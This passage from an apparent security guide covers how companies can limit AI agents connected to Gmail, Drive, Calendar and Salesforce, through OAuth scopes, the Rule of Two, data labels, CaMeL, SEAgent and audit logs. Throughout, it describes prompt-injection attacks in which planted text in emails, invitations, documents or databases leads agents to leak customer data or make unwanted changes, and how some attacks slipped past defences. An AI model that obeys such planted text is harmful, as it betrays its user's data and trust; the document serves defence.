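3. Changes that would be costly if wrong wait for a person. Anthropic's own example of logging sales calls works like this, since the user adds notes and approves the drafts before Claude creates any record. The nightly workflow could do the same by preparing its updates and invitations at night and leaving them for the saleswoman to approve in the morning.
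4. The agent has no access beyond what the task needs. The nightly workflow never uses Google Docs, so an agent that runs only this workflow has no reason to hold a connection to it.

The third condition takes the saleswoman a few minutes each morning, and she may start approving the list without reading it. But one short list of changes, with the day's emails beside it, would be easier to check than a series of separate requests in the middle of other work. She would also have a chance to wonder why a good customer had suddenly chosen another supplier.

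## Access scoping: limiting what the agent may do in each account

Access scoping means giving an agent only part of what its user can do in an account. An agent that prepares sales meetings, for example, needs to read its user's calendar but doesn't need to delete appointments. With connectors, companies limit access mainly through OAuth scopes. The connected service enforces these scopes, so they hold even if the model follows every instruction in planted text.

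Google has dozens of scopes, each of which allows certain operations. Salesforce has one main scope for agents and otherwise relies on the permissions of the user who made the connection.

### Gmail: reading, drafting and sending

Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* lists one Gmail scope that allows an agent to read the whole mailbox but change nothing, and another that allows it to send messages but not read any. An agent with only one of these scopes can't both read the saleswoman's mail and forward it.

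Google has no scope that covers only drafts, though many people would want the agent to write a draft and the user to send it. The gmail.compose scope lets a program manage drafts and also send them. Google requests this scope for its own Gmail server for agents, even though its example shows the agent saving a draft for the user to review. If a server offers a tool for drafting and none for sending, the agent can't send through it, but a thief could presumably send email by using the same token in another program. A company that wants drafts only should therefore check the server's list of tools as well as the consent screen.

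Another version of Google's guide adds two scopes, one for nearly every change to the mailbox and one for mail settings. The agent needs the settings scope only to create filters, which are standing rules for incoming mail. Planted text could make the agent create a filter that hides security warnings, and the filter would keep working after the session ended. Google limits the scope for forwarding rules to administrators, so an ordinary connector can't use it to keep sending copies of the user's mail to an outsider.

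Permission to read mail covers sign-in codes and password resets as well as meeting notes, because a scope limits the operation and not its purpose. Google has no scope for only mail from customers or mail from this week. It has one that excludes message bodies and attachments, which would hide most codes and reset links, but some sites put the code in the subject line. An agent with only this scope also couldn't read the customer's last message, which is mainly what the saleswoman wants the agent to do.

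### One chosen file or the whole Drive

The broadest Drive scope lets a program "do the same things you can do", according to Google's consent text. That includes deleting files, sharing them and removing other people's access. A user can't let the program search files without also letting it share them, because one scope covers both.

Google prefers that programs use a scope called drive.file, which covers only files that the user opens or creates with the program. The user picks a file, such as a price list, in a selection window, and the program cannot access the rest of her Drive. In an attack like GeminiJack, an agent with only this scope would not have retrieved the stranger's document unless the user had picked it.

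But drive.file also lets the program edit and delete the chosen files. Google says the scope works with all the same Drive resources as the broader scopes, so the program can presumably share the files too. An agent could copy text from an email into a new file and share that file with an outsider.

Google's Drive server combines read access to the whole Drive with the drive.file scope, so the agent can search everything but change only files it has opened or created for the user. This limits sabotage but does not keep the contents secret. Google's separate Docs server requests a scope that Google defines as covering the editing and deletion of all Google Docs documents. Someone who connects both servers therefore loses much of the protection against unwanted changes.

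A Drive permission can also affect Gmail. Google warns that a program allowed to modify a user's Apps Script files, which automate Google services, could change a script that has Gmail access so that it sends email.

### Reading and editing Calendar

The narrowest useful Calendar scope shows only when the user is busy. Google's *CalendarScopes* describes it as viewing "your availability in your calendars". An agent with this scope can answer "Am I free on Saturday?" without reading an event's description, which is where Miggo hid the instructions in its invitation. But the agent can't see who is coming to tomorrow's meeting.

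Agents that book meetings need an editing scope. Google lists 20 scopes for Calendar, and none separates creating an event from inviting guests. Some cover only calendars that the user owns or that the program itself created. These narrower scopes protect colleagues' calendars from unwanted changes, but the agent could presumably still send data out in an invitation.

In the guide to its agent servers, Google lists only read scopes for Calendar but also advertises that agents can schedule meetings. A company should rely on the scopes shown on its own consent screen.

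### Salesforce: the user's permissions and the choice of tools

Salesforce's *Scope Parameter Values* defines a scope called api that lets a program use the user's account through interfaces such as those for bulk data. Salesforce (2026) introduced a narrower scope, mcp_api, so that agents wouldn't need api. The narrower scope covers only Salesforce's hosted MCP servers, which are off until an administrator activates them.

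The administrator can then narrow the agent's tools. One of the standard servers described in Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* can only read records. An administrator can also write a fixed query, such as one for open deals with a meeting this week, and give the agent only that query.

Whatever the tool, it runs with the permissions of the person who signed in. Salesforce checks them at three levels:

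- Object permissions determine which kinds of record she can read, create, edit or delete, such as leads or contracts.
- Field-level security determines which fields she can see in those records, such as a customer's credit limit.
- Sharing rules determine which individual records she can open, such as those for her own region.

A saleswoman's agent can't see credit limits that are hidden from her. But if she can edit every lead in her region, the agent can too, provided it has a tool for editing.

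Salesforce advises companies to base an agent's permissions on what the agent needs, not on what a human user needs. That is hard when the agent uses a salesperson's permissions, because removing the agent's access to a field also removes the salesperson's. Salesforce rightly discourages running every session through one shared account, because the records would then not show whose agent did what. A company can instead limit the agent's tools, or give each salesperson a second login with fewer permissions for the agent, which would probably require another licence.

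Administrators can also label a tool as destructive so that the agent asks before using it. Salesforce warns that some agents may ignore such labels, so a label is no substitute for removing the tool.

The table shows what the narrower grants achieve in all four accounts.

| Account | Narrower grant | What it stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Headers and labels only | Reading message bodies and attachments, sending | Seeing senders, recipients and subject lines |
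| Gmail | Read only | Sending, deleting, changing | Reading everything, including sign-in codes |
| Gmail | Send only | Reading the mailbox | Sending any text to anyone in the user's name |
| Gmail | Drafts (gmail.compose) | Reading received mail | Sending without the user |
| Drive | Read only | Editing, deleting, sharing | Downloading every file |
| Drive | Chosen files only (drive.file) | Opening other existing files | Editing, deleting and probably sharing the chosen files |
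| Calendar | Availability only | Reading titles, guests and descriptions | Seeing when the user is busy |
| Calendar | Read events | Creating or changing events | Reading planted text in invitations |
| Salesforce | mcp_api instead of api | Direct use of the general programming interfaces | Everything the active servers' tools offer, within the user's permissions |
| Salesforce | Read-only server | Creating, editing or deleting records | Reading every record and field the user can see |
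| Salesforce | One fixed query | Requests for other data | Reading the query's results |

### Connectors that ask for too much

A narrow scope helps only if the connector's maker uses it. The public evidence on how often makers request too much access is mostly individual cases, so it can't support a percentage.

Two cases come from the user forum of n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a developer who needed only to send mail and use a calendar found that Google's consent screen also listed permission to read and modify mail, and full access to the mailbox. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, someone who had chosen read-only access got an error unless he granted every permission. Other users explained that n8n's built-in Gmail credential added the extra rights and recommended a custom one, which few office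 workers would set up.

CData, which makes connectors, acknowledges in its documentation that Google has read-only scopes for Calendar but that its own driver offers only the full-access scope. It also lists calendar.events as the scope for read-only access, although by Google's definition that scope allows both viewing and editing events.

Some services don't let users give an agent less access than they have themselves. MongoDB, a database company, tells customers that they can't delegate a subset of their permissions to an AI client, so the client can reach anything the customer's role allows.

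Google pushes developers towards narrower scopes. It reviews programs that request more sensitive scopes and rejects requests for permissions that only future features would need. This works well for a program with one job, but a general assistant has a feature for nearly everything, so it can justify nearly any scope. Google also puts reading mail in its strictest class and sending mail in a less strict one. That ranking makes sense for privacy, but when an agent can already read the mailbox, sending is the permission that lets data out.

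A Google Workspace administrator can set each app's access to Trusted, Limited, Specific Google data or Blocked, so companies don't have to leave the decision to each employee.

### What tighter limits cost in finished work

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tests finer limits than most scopes provide. Software placed between the agent and the service removes records and fields before they reach the model. For example, an agent summarising one engineering project receives only that project's issues, even if its credential gives access to many other projects.

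One study compared agents with and without software that removes protected fields before the model sees them. It ran 3,621 trials on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the software reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. Part of that drop was guaranteed, because a field the software removes can't reach the model.

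The restricted agents also completed fewer tasks, 60.9% compared with 79.1% for the unrestricted agents. But many of the unrestricted agents' successes involved a leak. When Millstone and colleagues counted only tasks finished safely, and gave each group of related tasks equal weight, the restricted agents scored 21.8 percentage points higher.

The limits did not fully protect the data. In four answers a model reconstructed a protected value it had never received, and in another trial an agent inferred hidden information from the number of rows returned. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, which uses a version of this design in its own product, so an independent test would be useful. Still, the share of tasks finished fell by about 18 percentage points, which suggests that scoping can make an agent less useful.

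### Browser agents: site lists, profiles and separate accounts

A browser agent with an inherited session has no scopes to narrow. For example, according to *MCP authorization and scopes*, part of the documentation for the identity software Casdoor, a program that presents a session cookie can use all the tools, while one that presents a token can use only those its scopes cover.

A company can instead restrict which sites the agent may use. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* and its guide to the browser built into its desktop app describe these settings:

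| Setting | Default on Team and Enterprise plans | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension | On, unless an Enterprise owner had already disabled it | Turning it off doesn't affect the built-in browser |
| Approved and blocked sites | Anthropic's own blocked categories apply | Everything the user can do on an approved site |
| Permission by role (Enterprise plans with custom roles) | Separate from access to Cowork | The same site access for everyone who has it |
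| Built-in browser | On, unless an Enterprise owner had turned it off | Users can still sign in to sites there |
| Importing logins into the built-in browser | On | Logins imported earlier survive after an owner turns this off |
| Filling in passwords from 1Password | Off | Users can still sign in themselves |

In organisations that have switched on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA (the American health privacy law), the extension, the built-in browser and login import stay off until an owner enables them.

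Anthropic recommends starting with a short list of approved sites. The same list applies to both the extension and the built-in browser, which saves work, but it doesn't limit what the agent may do on each approved site.

Google Forms shares a host name with Google Docs, so a list that approves the whole host for the saleswoman's documents also lets the agent open an attacker's form. Wang, Chen and colleagues found agents filling in such a form with private data. The list controls only which pages Claude may open and act on, so a script inside an approved page could presumably still contact other servers, as the one in Zenity's Gmail attack did.

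Blocking the agent from Slack wouldn't have protected the victim's Slack account in that attack either, because the attacker signed in from his own browser with a code from her Gmail. The agent needed to be blocked from her Gmail instead.

The saleswoman can limit the agent's access by giving it a separate browser profile. Chrome keeps each profile's cookies apart, so she can install the extension in a second profile and sign in there only to the sites the agent needs. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, advises keeping email, cloud consoles and source code out of agents' profiles. He works for Akto, a company that sells security for agents, but following this advice doesn't require buying anything. The main limitation is that connectors belong to the Claude account, not the browser profile. If she has connected Gmail, a Cowork session in the second profile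 can still read it, though the Gmail connector has scopes that limit what it can do.

The built-in browser offers similar separation as long as nobody imports logins into it. But if the user also has the Chrome extension, a task meant for the built-in browser could end up in Chrome, where she is logged in to all her accounts. Anthropic says that if she asks for a browser without specifying which one and her preferred browser is unavailable, Claude tells her so and continues in the other. A company that depends on the separation should turn the extension off.

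Companies can also give the agent its own low-privilege account at each service. This works most like a scope, because the service enforces the account's rights even when the agent uses a browser. The saleswoman could give that account read-only access to one Drive folder and let it see only the busy times on her calendar. For mail, a filter could forward messages from known customers to the agent's mailbox, which would keep out password resets and sign-in codes. No Gmail scope can separate messages this way. A customer's email may still contain planted text, and someone has to maintain the filter and pay for the extra accounts.

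### Tokens for a single task

Access grants tend to last far longer than the tasks they are for. Salesforce's June 2026 post says its refresh tokens last a year by default, but its *Create an External Client App* page says they remain valid indefinitely and recommends 30 days or less. Google issues a refresh token only if the program asks for one. Without it, the user has to sign in again about every hour, so access would lapse soon after she left her desk, and the nightly workflow would stop working.

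Short access-token lifetimes help mainly against stolen tokens. An agent follows planted text while it is working on a real task, so a token that lasts only an hour still leaves enough time for an attack.

Two extensions of OAuth can limit a token to the task itself. Token exchange, which the internet standard RFC 8693 defined in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another, usually with less access. Rich authorization requests, from RFC 9396 in 2023, let a program describe the access it wants in detail instead of naming a scope. A company could combine them like this:

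1. The saleswoman asks for help with tomorrow's meeting, and software outside the model looks up the customer's number.
2. That software sends her existing token, the agent's own token and a description of the access to the authorisation server, which issues tokens.
3. The server checks that she has this access and may pass it on.
4. It returns a token that expires after a few minutes.
5. The customer database accepts the token for that customer's records and refuses everything else.

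The request in the second step might look like this, in simplified form and with invented values:

```
grant_type: token exchange
subject_token: (the saleswoman's token)
actor_token: (the agent's token)
authorization_details:
  type: customer_record
  identifier: customer-4821
  actions: read
  datatypes: contacts, call_notes
```

If the agent can access only one customer's records, the database would reject a request for the whole customer list, even if an instruction hidden in an email prompted the request. It matters that the model doesn't choose the customer number, because a stranger's calendar invitation could influence that choice. Requests such as "Find out which customers are unhappy" are harder to scope, since nobody can list the necessary records in advance.

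Adoption lags far behind the standards. Salesforce's hosted servers accept only the OAuth flow in which a user signs in through a browser, so an agent can't get access by exchanging tokens. Salesforce also says that Claude and ChatGPT support fewer OAuth flows than it does. The setup guides for Google's and Salesforce's agent servers use fixed scopes and don't mention rich authorization requests. Millstone and colleagues point out that task-specific tokens help only when the authorisation server knows the task and every service can enforce the result. For now, a company that wants such tokens for these four accounts would have to build much of the system itself.

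### The four accounts after scoping

With full access to Gmail, Docs, Calendar and Salesforce, the saleswoman's agent had 64 routes for a leak and 16 for a harmful change. Suppose her company makes everything read-only except Gmail, where the agent can read and send. Three of the four exit routes disappear, which leaves

4 × 4 × 1 = 16

leak routes. The routes for a harmful change fall to 4 × 1 = 4, all of which end in an email sent in her name. Planted text can no longer make the agent cancel a meeting or mark a Salesforce deal as lost.

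However, the expected loss from theft doesn't fall. It stays at 0.158V in the earlier example with assumed numbers, because an attacker needs only one exit. The company's job is simpler, though, because it has one exit to guard instead of four.

Now suppose it replaces read access to the whole Drive with drive.file, and the saleswoman picks only files that outsiders can't write in. This closes an entry point, but the permission to share chosen files adds an exit. The number of leak routes rises to 3 × 4 × 2 = 24. If the chosen files hold 5% of what her Drive is worth, the expected loss is

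(1 − 0.99^3) × 3.05V ≈ 0.091V

This is over 40% lower, even though there are more routes, because much less data sits behind them.

| Access | Leak routes | Harmful-change routes | Expected loss from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to all four accounts | 64 | 16 | 0.158V |
| Read-only, except that Gmail can also send | 16 | 4 | 0.158V |
| The same, with chosen files instead of the whole Drive | 24 | 6 | 0.091V |
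| Read-only everywhere | 0 | 0 | None through these accounts |

The zeros in the last row leave out web requests and links in the agent's chat window.

With read-only access to every account, the saleswoman's agent can still do everything her meeting preparation requires. It can find tomorrow's meeting, read the latest emails, open the proposal and check the customer's record, and she reads its notes in the agent's own window. Read-only access restricts the nightly workflow much more. It can no longer update leads or book meetings, so she would have to enter those changes herself in the morning. With drive.file, she would also have to pick the proposal before each meeting, and the agent couldn't find one she had forgotten.

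## Limiting what may pass from one account to another

The saleswoman's agent needs permission to read Salesforce and send mail so that it can answer customers' emails about their contracts. The same permissions let it mail the whole customer list to a stranger. Neither service blocks this theft, because Salesforce checks only the reading and Gmail checks only the sending. A rule that blocks it has to cover both steps together.

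### The Agents Rule of Two

The simplest rule of this kind limits which abilities one agent may combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- A: The agent processes untrustworthy inputs, such as email from strangers.
- B: It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, Meta wants agents to have at most two of these properties in a session. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

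Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, and McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, says the rule generalises that idea. An agent that reads outside email and can delete customer records, but can't send anything, has all three of Meta's properties but not the full trifecta.

The rule sets one factor to zero in the earlier count of leak routes, E × D × X. Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or email untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft.

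The saleswoman's meeting preparation complies with the rule if the agent only writes notes in its own window and can't open web addresses it has made up. Her nightly workflow has all three properties, so it has to wait for her approval in the morning. Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for background tasks like this.

An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could research a new customer on the open web, then give up its ability to communicate before reading Salesforce. It can't regain that ability in the same session, because text from the web is still in its context.

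*Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, welcomed the rule as a hard boundary. Evoke Security (2025) called it a good starting point but objected that it limits what agents can do and that human confirmation shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails".

Meta's diagram also overstates how much the rule protects. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), it labels every pair of properties "Safe", but an agent with A and C can still post spam, and one with A and B can still give its user false information. Meta is more careful in the text, where it claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences.

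The rule is also too coarse for much office work. It treats emailing a customer her own invoice the same as emailing a stranger the customer list, because an agent needs the same three properties to do either.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control can tell those two messages apart. Software outside the model attaches labels to each piece of data according to its source, and the labels stay with the data as the agent uses it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two labels, one for untrusted data and one for secret data. A value can have either, both or neither. Anything the agent derives from two values x and y gets the labels of both:

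label(result) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

Suppose the saleswoman asks her agent to send a customer the renewal price. An attacker posing as the customer has emailed her a new address.

| Value | Source | Untrusted | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The saleswoman | No | No |
| The new address | An outside email | Yes | No |
| The renewal price | A Salesforce record | No | Yes |
| A draft that quotes the email and states the price | Both | Yes | Yes |

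The company's rule is that text from an outside email may not choose the recipient of customer data. In terms of labels, if the body of a message is secret, its recipient must not be untrusted. The check works like this:

1. The agent proposes a message with the price in the body and the new address as the recipient.
2. The software looks up the labels and finds a secret body and an untrusted recipient.
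3. It refuses the call, and Gmail never receives the message.

The software doesn't judge the wording of the email, so writing persuasively doesn't help an attacker. If the agent takes the address from the customer's contact record, the message goes out. But some Salesforce records come from the public enquiry form, so the company has to label individual records or fields rather than trust the whole database.

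Restricting recipients isn't enough on its own, because a genuine customer shouldn't receive another customer's prices. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a similar problem in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, using an agent that uploads status reports to an approved service. When planted text contained an instruction to send a file of secrets to the same service, a rule that checked only the destination allowed the upload. Cutting off the network stopped the attacks but also the legitimate uploads.

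Singh and Srinivasa then blocked any upload that contained a complete line from the secret file. Two attacks got past this by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. In a smaller test, requiring the report to match an exact template stopped both attacks, but it also rejected two harmless formatting variations until they relaxed the template. These were small tests of a single model, but they show why a label should also record who may read the data. With such a label, the renewal price could go to that customer and to nobody else outside the company.

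### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines such labels with the plan-then-execute pattern. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model, which never sees outside content, writes the plan as a short program.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the outside content. It can return a value, such as an address found in an email, but it can't use tools.
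3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against the company's policies.

A plan alone doesn't protect the values to be filled in later. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a smart-home example. The owner asked the agent to let in her daughter, whose ID was in a recent message, but text planted in that message supplied the attacker's ID instead. CaMeL carried out the right steps in the right order and gave the attacker access. A policy against untrusted IDs could have stopped this, but it would also have blocked the owner's request when the message was genuine.

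The main test for such designs is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in office, Slack, banking and travel settings, and planted instructions meant to divert the agent. According to Singh and Srinivasa, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Later tests found a larger drop in usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. That paper proposes a rival system, and the comparison required changes to CaMeL's code, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

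Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for several cooperating agents, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They switched off CaMeL's data policies, so these losses come from its planning alone. Garby and colleagues report that switching the policies on halves CaMeL's task completion in AgentDojo's banking tasks. Those policies would keep the customer list from leaving, so a company that wants this protection can expect to lose more than 13.4 points.

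In the same study, CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Most of the improvement came from older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while Fable 5 started at 1.5% and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The case for using CaMeL with the newest models therefore depends more on attacks missing from the benchmark than on these scores.

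The few remaining attacks all crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, an agent read job applications from a database and a second agent passed a summary to a third, which sent messages. All three used CaMeL. But the third agent treated everything it received as its user's instructions, including text that an attacker had planted in the database, so it emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data through separate channels. After the fix, no attacks succeeded, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points.

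Data can also leak without being copied. Suppose a program sends an email saying "yes" only if a customer's discount exceeds 20%. The email contains no customer data, but its arrival reveals that the discount exceeds 20%. CaMeL blocks this case. Garby and colleagues found a variant that it misses, in which the secret determines whether the program changes another value and the email depends on that value. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 23.1% of its test attacks, which plant misleading data, succeeded against CaMeL with its normal tracking. None succeeded against a strict mode that also tracks such indirect influence.

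### Mandatory access control

In mandatory access control, the system enforces central rules on every program, whatever its own permissions. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework for agents. It labels whole tools, unlike CaMeL, which tracks individual values. The labels cover what a tool acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how much harm it could do, whether its results are trustworthy, and whether they are personal.

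As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools have passed information to which. Before each new tool call, it checks the graph against its rules. One rule blocks the email tool if highly sensitive personal data has reached the agent. Another blocks any change of moderate or high sensitivity after the agent has read unfiltered content from outside.

Ji and colleagues tested these rules on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 tools. In AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent. No attacks succeeded against SEAgent in either benchmark, which is unsurprising because the rules forbid the kinds of action the attacks require.

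They used other benchmarks to measure how much SEAgent reduced performance. On API-Bank, which has 214 tasks, average accuracy in choosing tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. For tasks with two tools it fell from 74.39% to 50.00%, though SEAgent's memory component may account for part of this drop. A separate version of the test produced only two false alarms, both after the agent had read Wikipedia.

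The loss would probably be larger in an office, because the saleswoman's nightly workflow reads outside email and then updates Salesforce, which the second rule blocks. SEAgent can also check details such as the recipient's domain, so a company could write narrower rules, but Ji and colleagues' results are for the broad rules.

### Checking calls at the tool boundary

Both designs leave the final decision to software outside the model. OpenAI similarly advises companies that policy controls must hold even when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". The data-removing software that Millstone and colleagues tested sits at the tool boundary, where an agent sends calls to a service and receives the results. It can also refuse a call or hold it for approval. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and an agent's builder can only narrow it.

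The study also shows why the check has to come early. Giving some agents written rules about handling data reduced the share of answers that revealed an exact secret from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. A second model that reviewed the agent's messages did little better. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, 58.6% of reviewed trials still failed, compared with none using the boundary software, because the reviewer saw each message only after the tools had returned data or made changes.

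The drop in completed tasks in the study may overstate the disruption to ordinary work. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy was supposed to refuse or hold, and the evaluation counted those as unfinished. Only five tasks involved a call that should pass unchanged, so the study can't show how often such software would obstruct routine work.

Millstone and colleagues argue for, but don't test, several features that matter when accounts are joined. They tested whether the software could hold a call, but not whether it could safely resume the call after approval. They also didn't test rules that depend on earlier actions, such as "No email to outsiders after reading the customer list," so the evidence for tool boundaries doesn't yet cover the theft this section began with.

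Some of these controls are already available in products. Millstone and colleagues describe Redpanda's own product and Amazon's AgentCore Policy, which permits or forbids individual tool calls and can take earlier events into account. But such software controls only the calls that pass through it, so a connector running directly from Claude to Gmail would bypass it.

CaMeL, SEAgent and TACIT remain research systems. TACIT tracks data without separating the planning model from the reading model, and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that it completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. A company can apply the Rule of Two now, without new software, by choosing which connectors to combine.

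### Writing the rules and allowing exceptions

Someone has to decide what counts as secret, who may receive it, and which sources to trust. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* warns that complete policies are much harder to define in real settings than in tests. Software can find contradictory rules, but it can't determine whether a rule reflects what the company wants.

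Tools often don't declare the structure of their results. Millstone and colleagues cite a survey of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers in which only 234 did. Without a declared structure, software can't easily remove the credit limit from a customer record while keeping the phone number.

A company can benefit from even a partial policy, though. It could start with one rule for its customer data and rely on scopes for the rest. Ji and colleagues reduced the work of labeling by having a language model propose the labels and then checking them by hand, but a wrong label could still leave an unnoticed gap in the policy.

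Labels also tend to spread. If the agent reads one outside email and one customer record, its meeting notes are both untrusted and secret, and so is anything it writes from them. After enough steps, the rules may block nearly everything. SEAgent limits this by clearing the agent's context after each request and restoring only the earlier material needed for the next request, along with that material's history.

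Garby and colleagues instead let a program remove the untrusted label in an explicit step that an auditor can find later. For example, the saleswoman could confirm that the new address belongs to the customer. The address would then count as trusted, but the price would stay secret. This seems better than loosening a rule for everyone, but it depends on her actually checking the address.

People may approve such exceptions out of habit, and Meta mentions users who blindly confirm warnings. SEAgent offers an "Always allow this pattern" option, which creates a permanent exception that takes priority over other rules. If the saleswoman chooses it to send a price list, she may also allow a later theft that follows the same path.

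Single-use approvals, which LayerX recommended for Claude in Chrome, would reduce this risk. Each request should show the address, where it came from and which customer's data the message contains. Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when approval requests increase. Frequent requests may mean that a rule blocks normal work, a problem that can be fixed without asking employees to be more careful.

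### Browser agents that act by clicking

These methods work best when the agent makes typed tool calls. A call to send an email specifies the recipient and the body, so software can check the label on each. A browser agent's action may be just a click at a point on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that point. A rule about clicks therefore gives the software nothing definite to check.

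Foerster and colleagues got the planning half of CaMeL to work. Their planner never sees the screen, so it writes a program with branches for what the agent might find, such as a cookie banner or a login page. These programs averaged 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. They report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, which was true of 62 of 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the first attempt, 31 tasks (28.4%) succeeded. These results are from 2025 models, and newer ones may plan better.

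The fixed program prevents planted text from adding new actions, but an attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. In one test, a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Two kinds of cross-checking did not reliably stop such attacks. Foerster and colleagues left out policies on data because those policies work only when actions have a definite meaning.

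Checking the browser's network requests may be more practical, because a click on "Send" eventually produces a request containing the message and its recipient. Foerster and colleagues mention ceLLMate, a research system that applies rules at this level, and consider it well suited to browser agents. Someone would presumably have to work out what each site's requests mean and update the rules when the site changes.

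Rules on connectors don't cover what an agent does in a browser during the same session. The saleswoman's agent could read a customer record through the Salesforce connector, then type it into a web form without going through any connector. A company that relies on these rules should therefore keep the browser out of any session that reads customer data, or limit it to sites where outsiders can't receive what the agent types.

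## Audit logs and revocation: finding and stopping misuse across accounts

Scopes and data rules won't stop every attack, so a company also needs to be able to find out what an agent did and cut off its access. It relies on audit logs, which are services' records of who did what and when. Most events enter the log once they are complete, according to Google's *Drive log events*, so a log can't prevent the first loss, but it can help the company notice that loss and keep it from growing.

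### What a record has to hold

An investigator needs to know who or what started a task, what the agent read, what it did next, which token it used, and who approved the action. A full record of the saleswoman's nightly workflow might show that her timer started it at ten, that the agent read a specific email from an outsider, and that it then created an invitation with the Calendar token she granted in March. The record would also show that nobody approved the invitation because approvals were off.

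Neither Google nor Salesforce can write all of that, because each sees only the calls it receives. Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* lists what Google records when a connector makes a call. Each entry has the application, the method it called (a command such as reading a message), the user on whose behalf it called, and the size of the response. Other Google logs add some details:

| Question | What Google records for a connector | What is missing |
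|---|---|---|
| Who started the task? | The user for whom the app acted | Whether she, a timer or another program started it |
| What did the agent read? | The method and the size of the response | In the OAuth log, which message or event it was |
| What did it do next? | File activity in the Drive log, mail activity in the Gmail log | Any link back to what the agent had read |
| Under which token? | The app's client ID and the scopes the user granted | Which of several tokens for the same app |
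| Who approved it? | The user's original consent to the app | Whether anyone approved this particular action |

The amount of detail in the record also depends on the company's Google plan. Google's OAuth log includes individual API calls only on Enterprise Standard and Plus, Education Standard and Plus, and Cloud Identity Premium, according to *OAuth log events*. On other plans, an administrator can see in this log that an employee connected Claude to Gmail, but not what Claude did there. Google logs its own assistant, Gemini, separately. Since September 2025, the Gmail log has included an entry each time Gemini reads a message for a user, according to Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025).

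Salesforce's most useful record is Event Monitoring, which can include the text of database queries. Unit 42's security researchers advise checking it "if enabled", so some companies may discover after a theft that they never turned it on.

The rest of the record has to come from the agent's maker, because only its software handles the request, the timer and the click on "Allow". Before connecting an agent, a company should check whether its plan lets administrators export these records, and whether they cover browser sessions and scheduled tasks as well as chats. The records should also show how each request reached the agent. In ClaudeBleed, Claude treated another extension's order as the user's, so anyone reading a history that listed it only as a user request would blame the wrong party.

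### Telling the agent from the user

When a connector acts in Google Drive, the Drive log records the application's name and client ID. According to Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery*, the client type in the Gmail log distinguishes API calls from web use.

A browser agent works in the user's session, so it has no client ID at Gmail or Drive. By Google's definitions, the logs should record its actions as the saleswoman's web use, from her IP address. Google has been adding device details to many of its logs, according to an announcement reposted by Devicebase. Those details could reveal a thief using another computer, but they would not reveal an agent running in her own browser.

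An application's name in the log can mislead too, because a thief who uses a connector's token appears under the connector's name. After thieves stole tokens from Salesloft's chat product, Drift, the company told customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of internet addresses, so a successful connection from any other address was suspect, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The same check could expose a stolen connector token if the agent's maker publishes its addresses. It wouldn't expose an agent that obeys planted text, because the real agent makes those calls from its usual address.

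The table applies these distinctions to the saleswoman's agent. It is an inference from the documentation, not the result of a test.

| Who is acting | Application in the log | Address | Best remaining clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saleswoman in her browser | None | Hers | Her memory |
| A browser agent, hijacked or not | None | Hers | The agent's own history |
| A connector that obeys planted text | The agent | The agent maker's | What the agent read beforehand |
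| A thief with the connector's token | The agent | Unfamiliar | The address |

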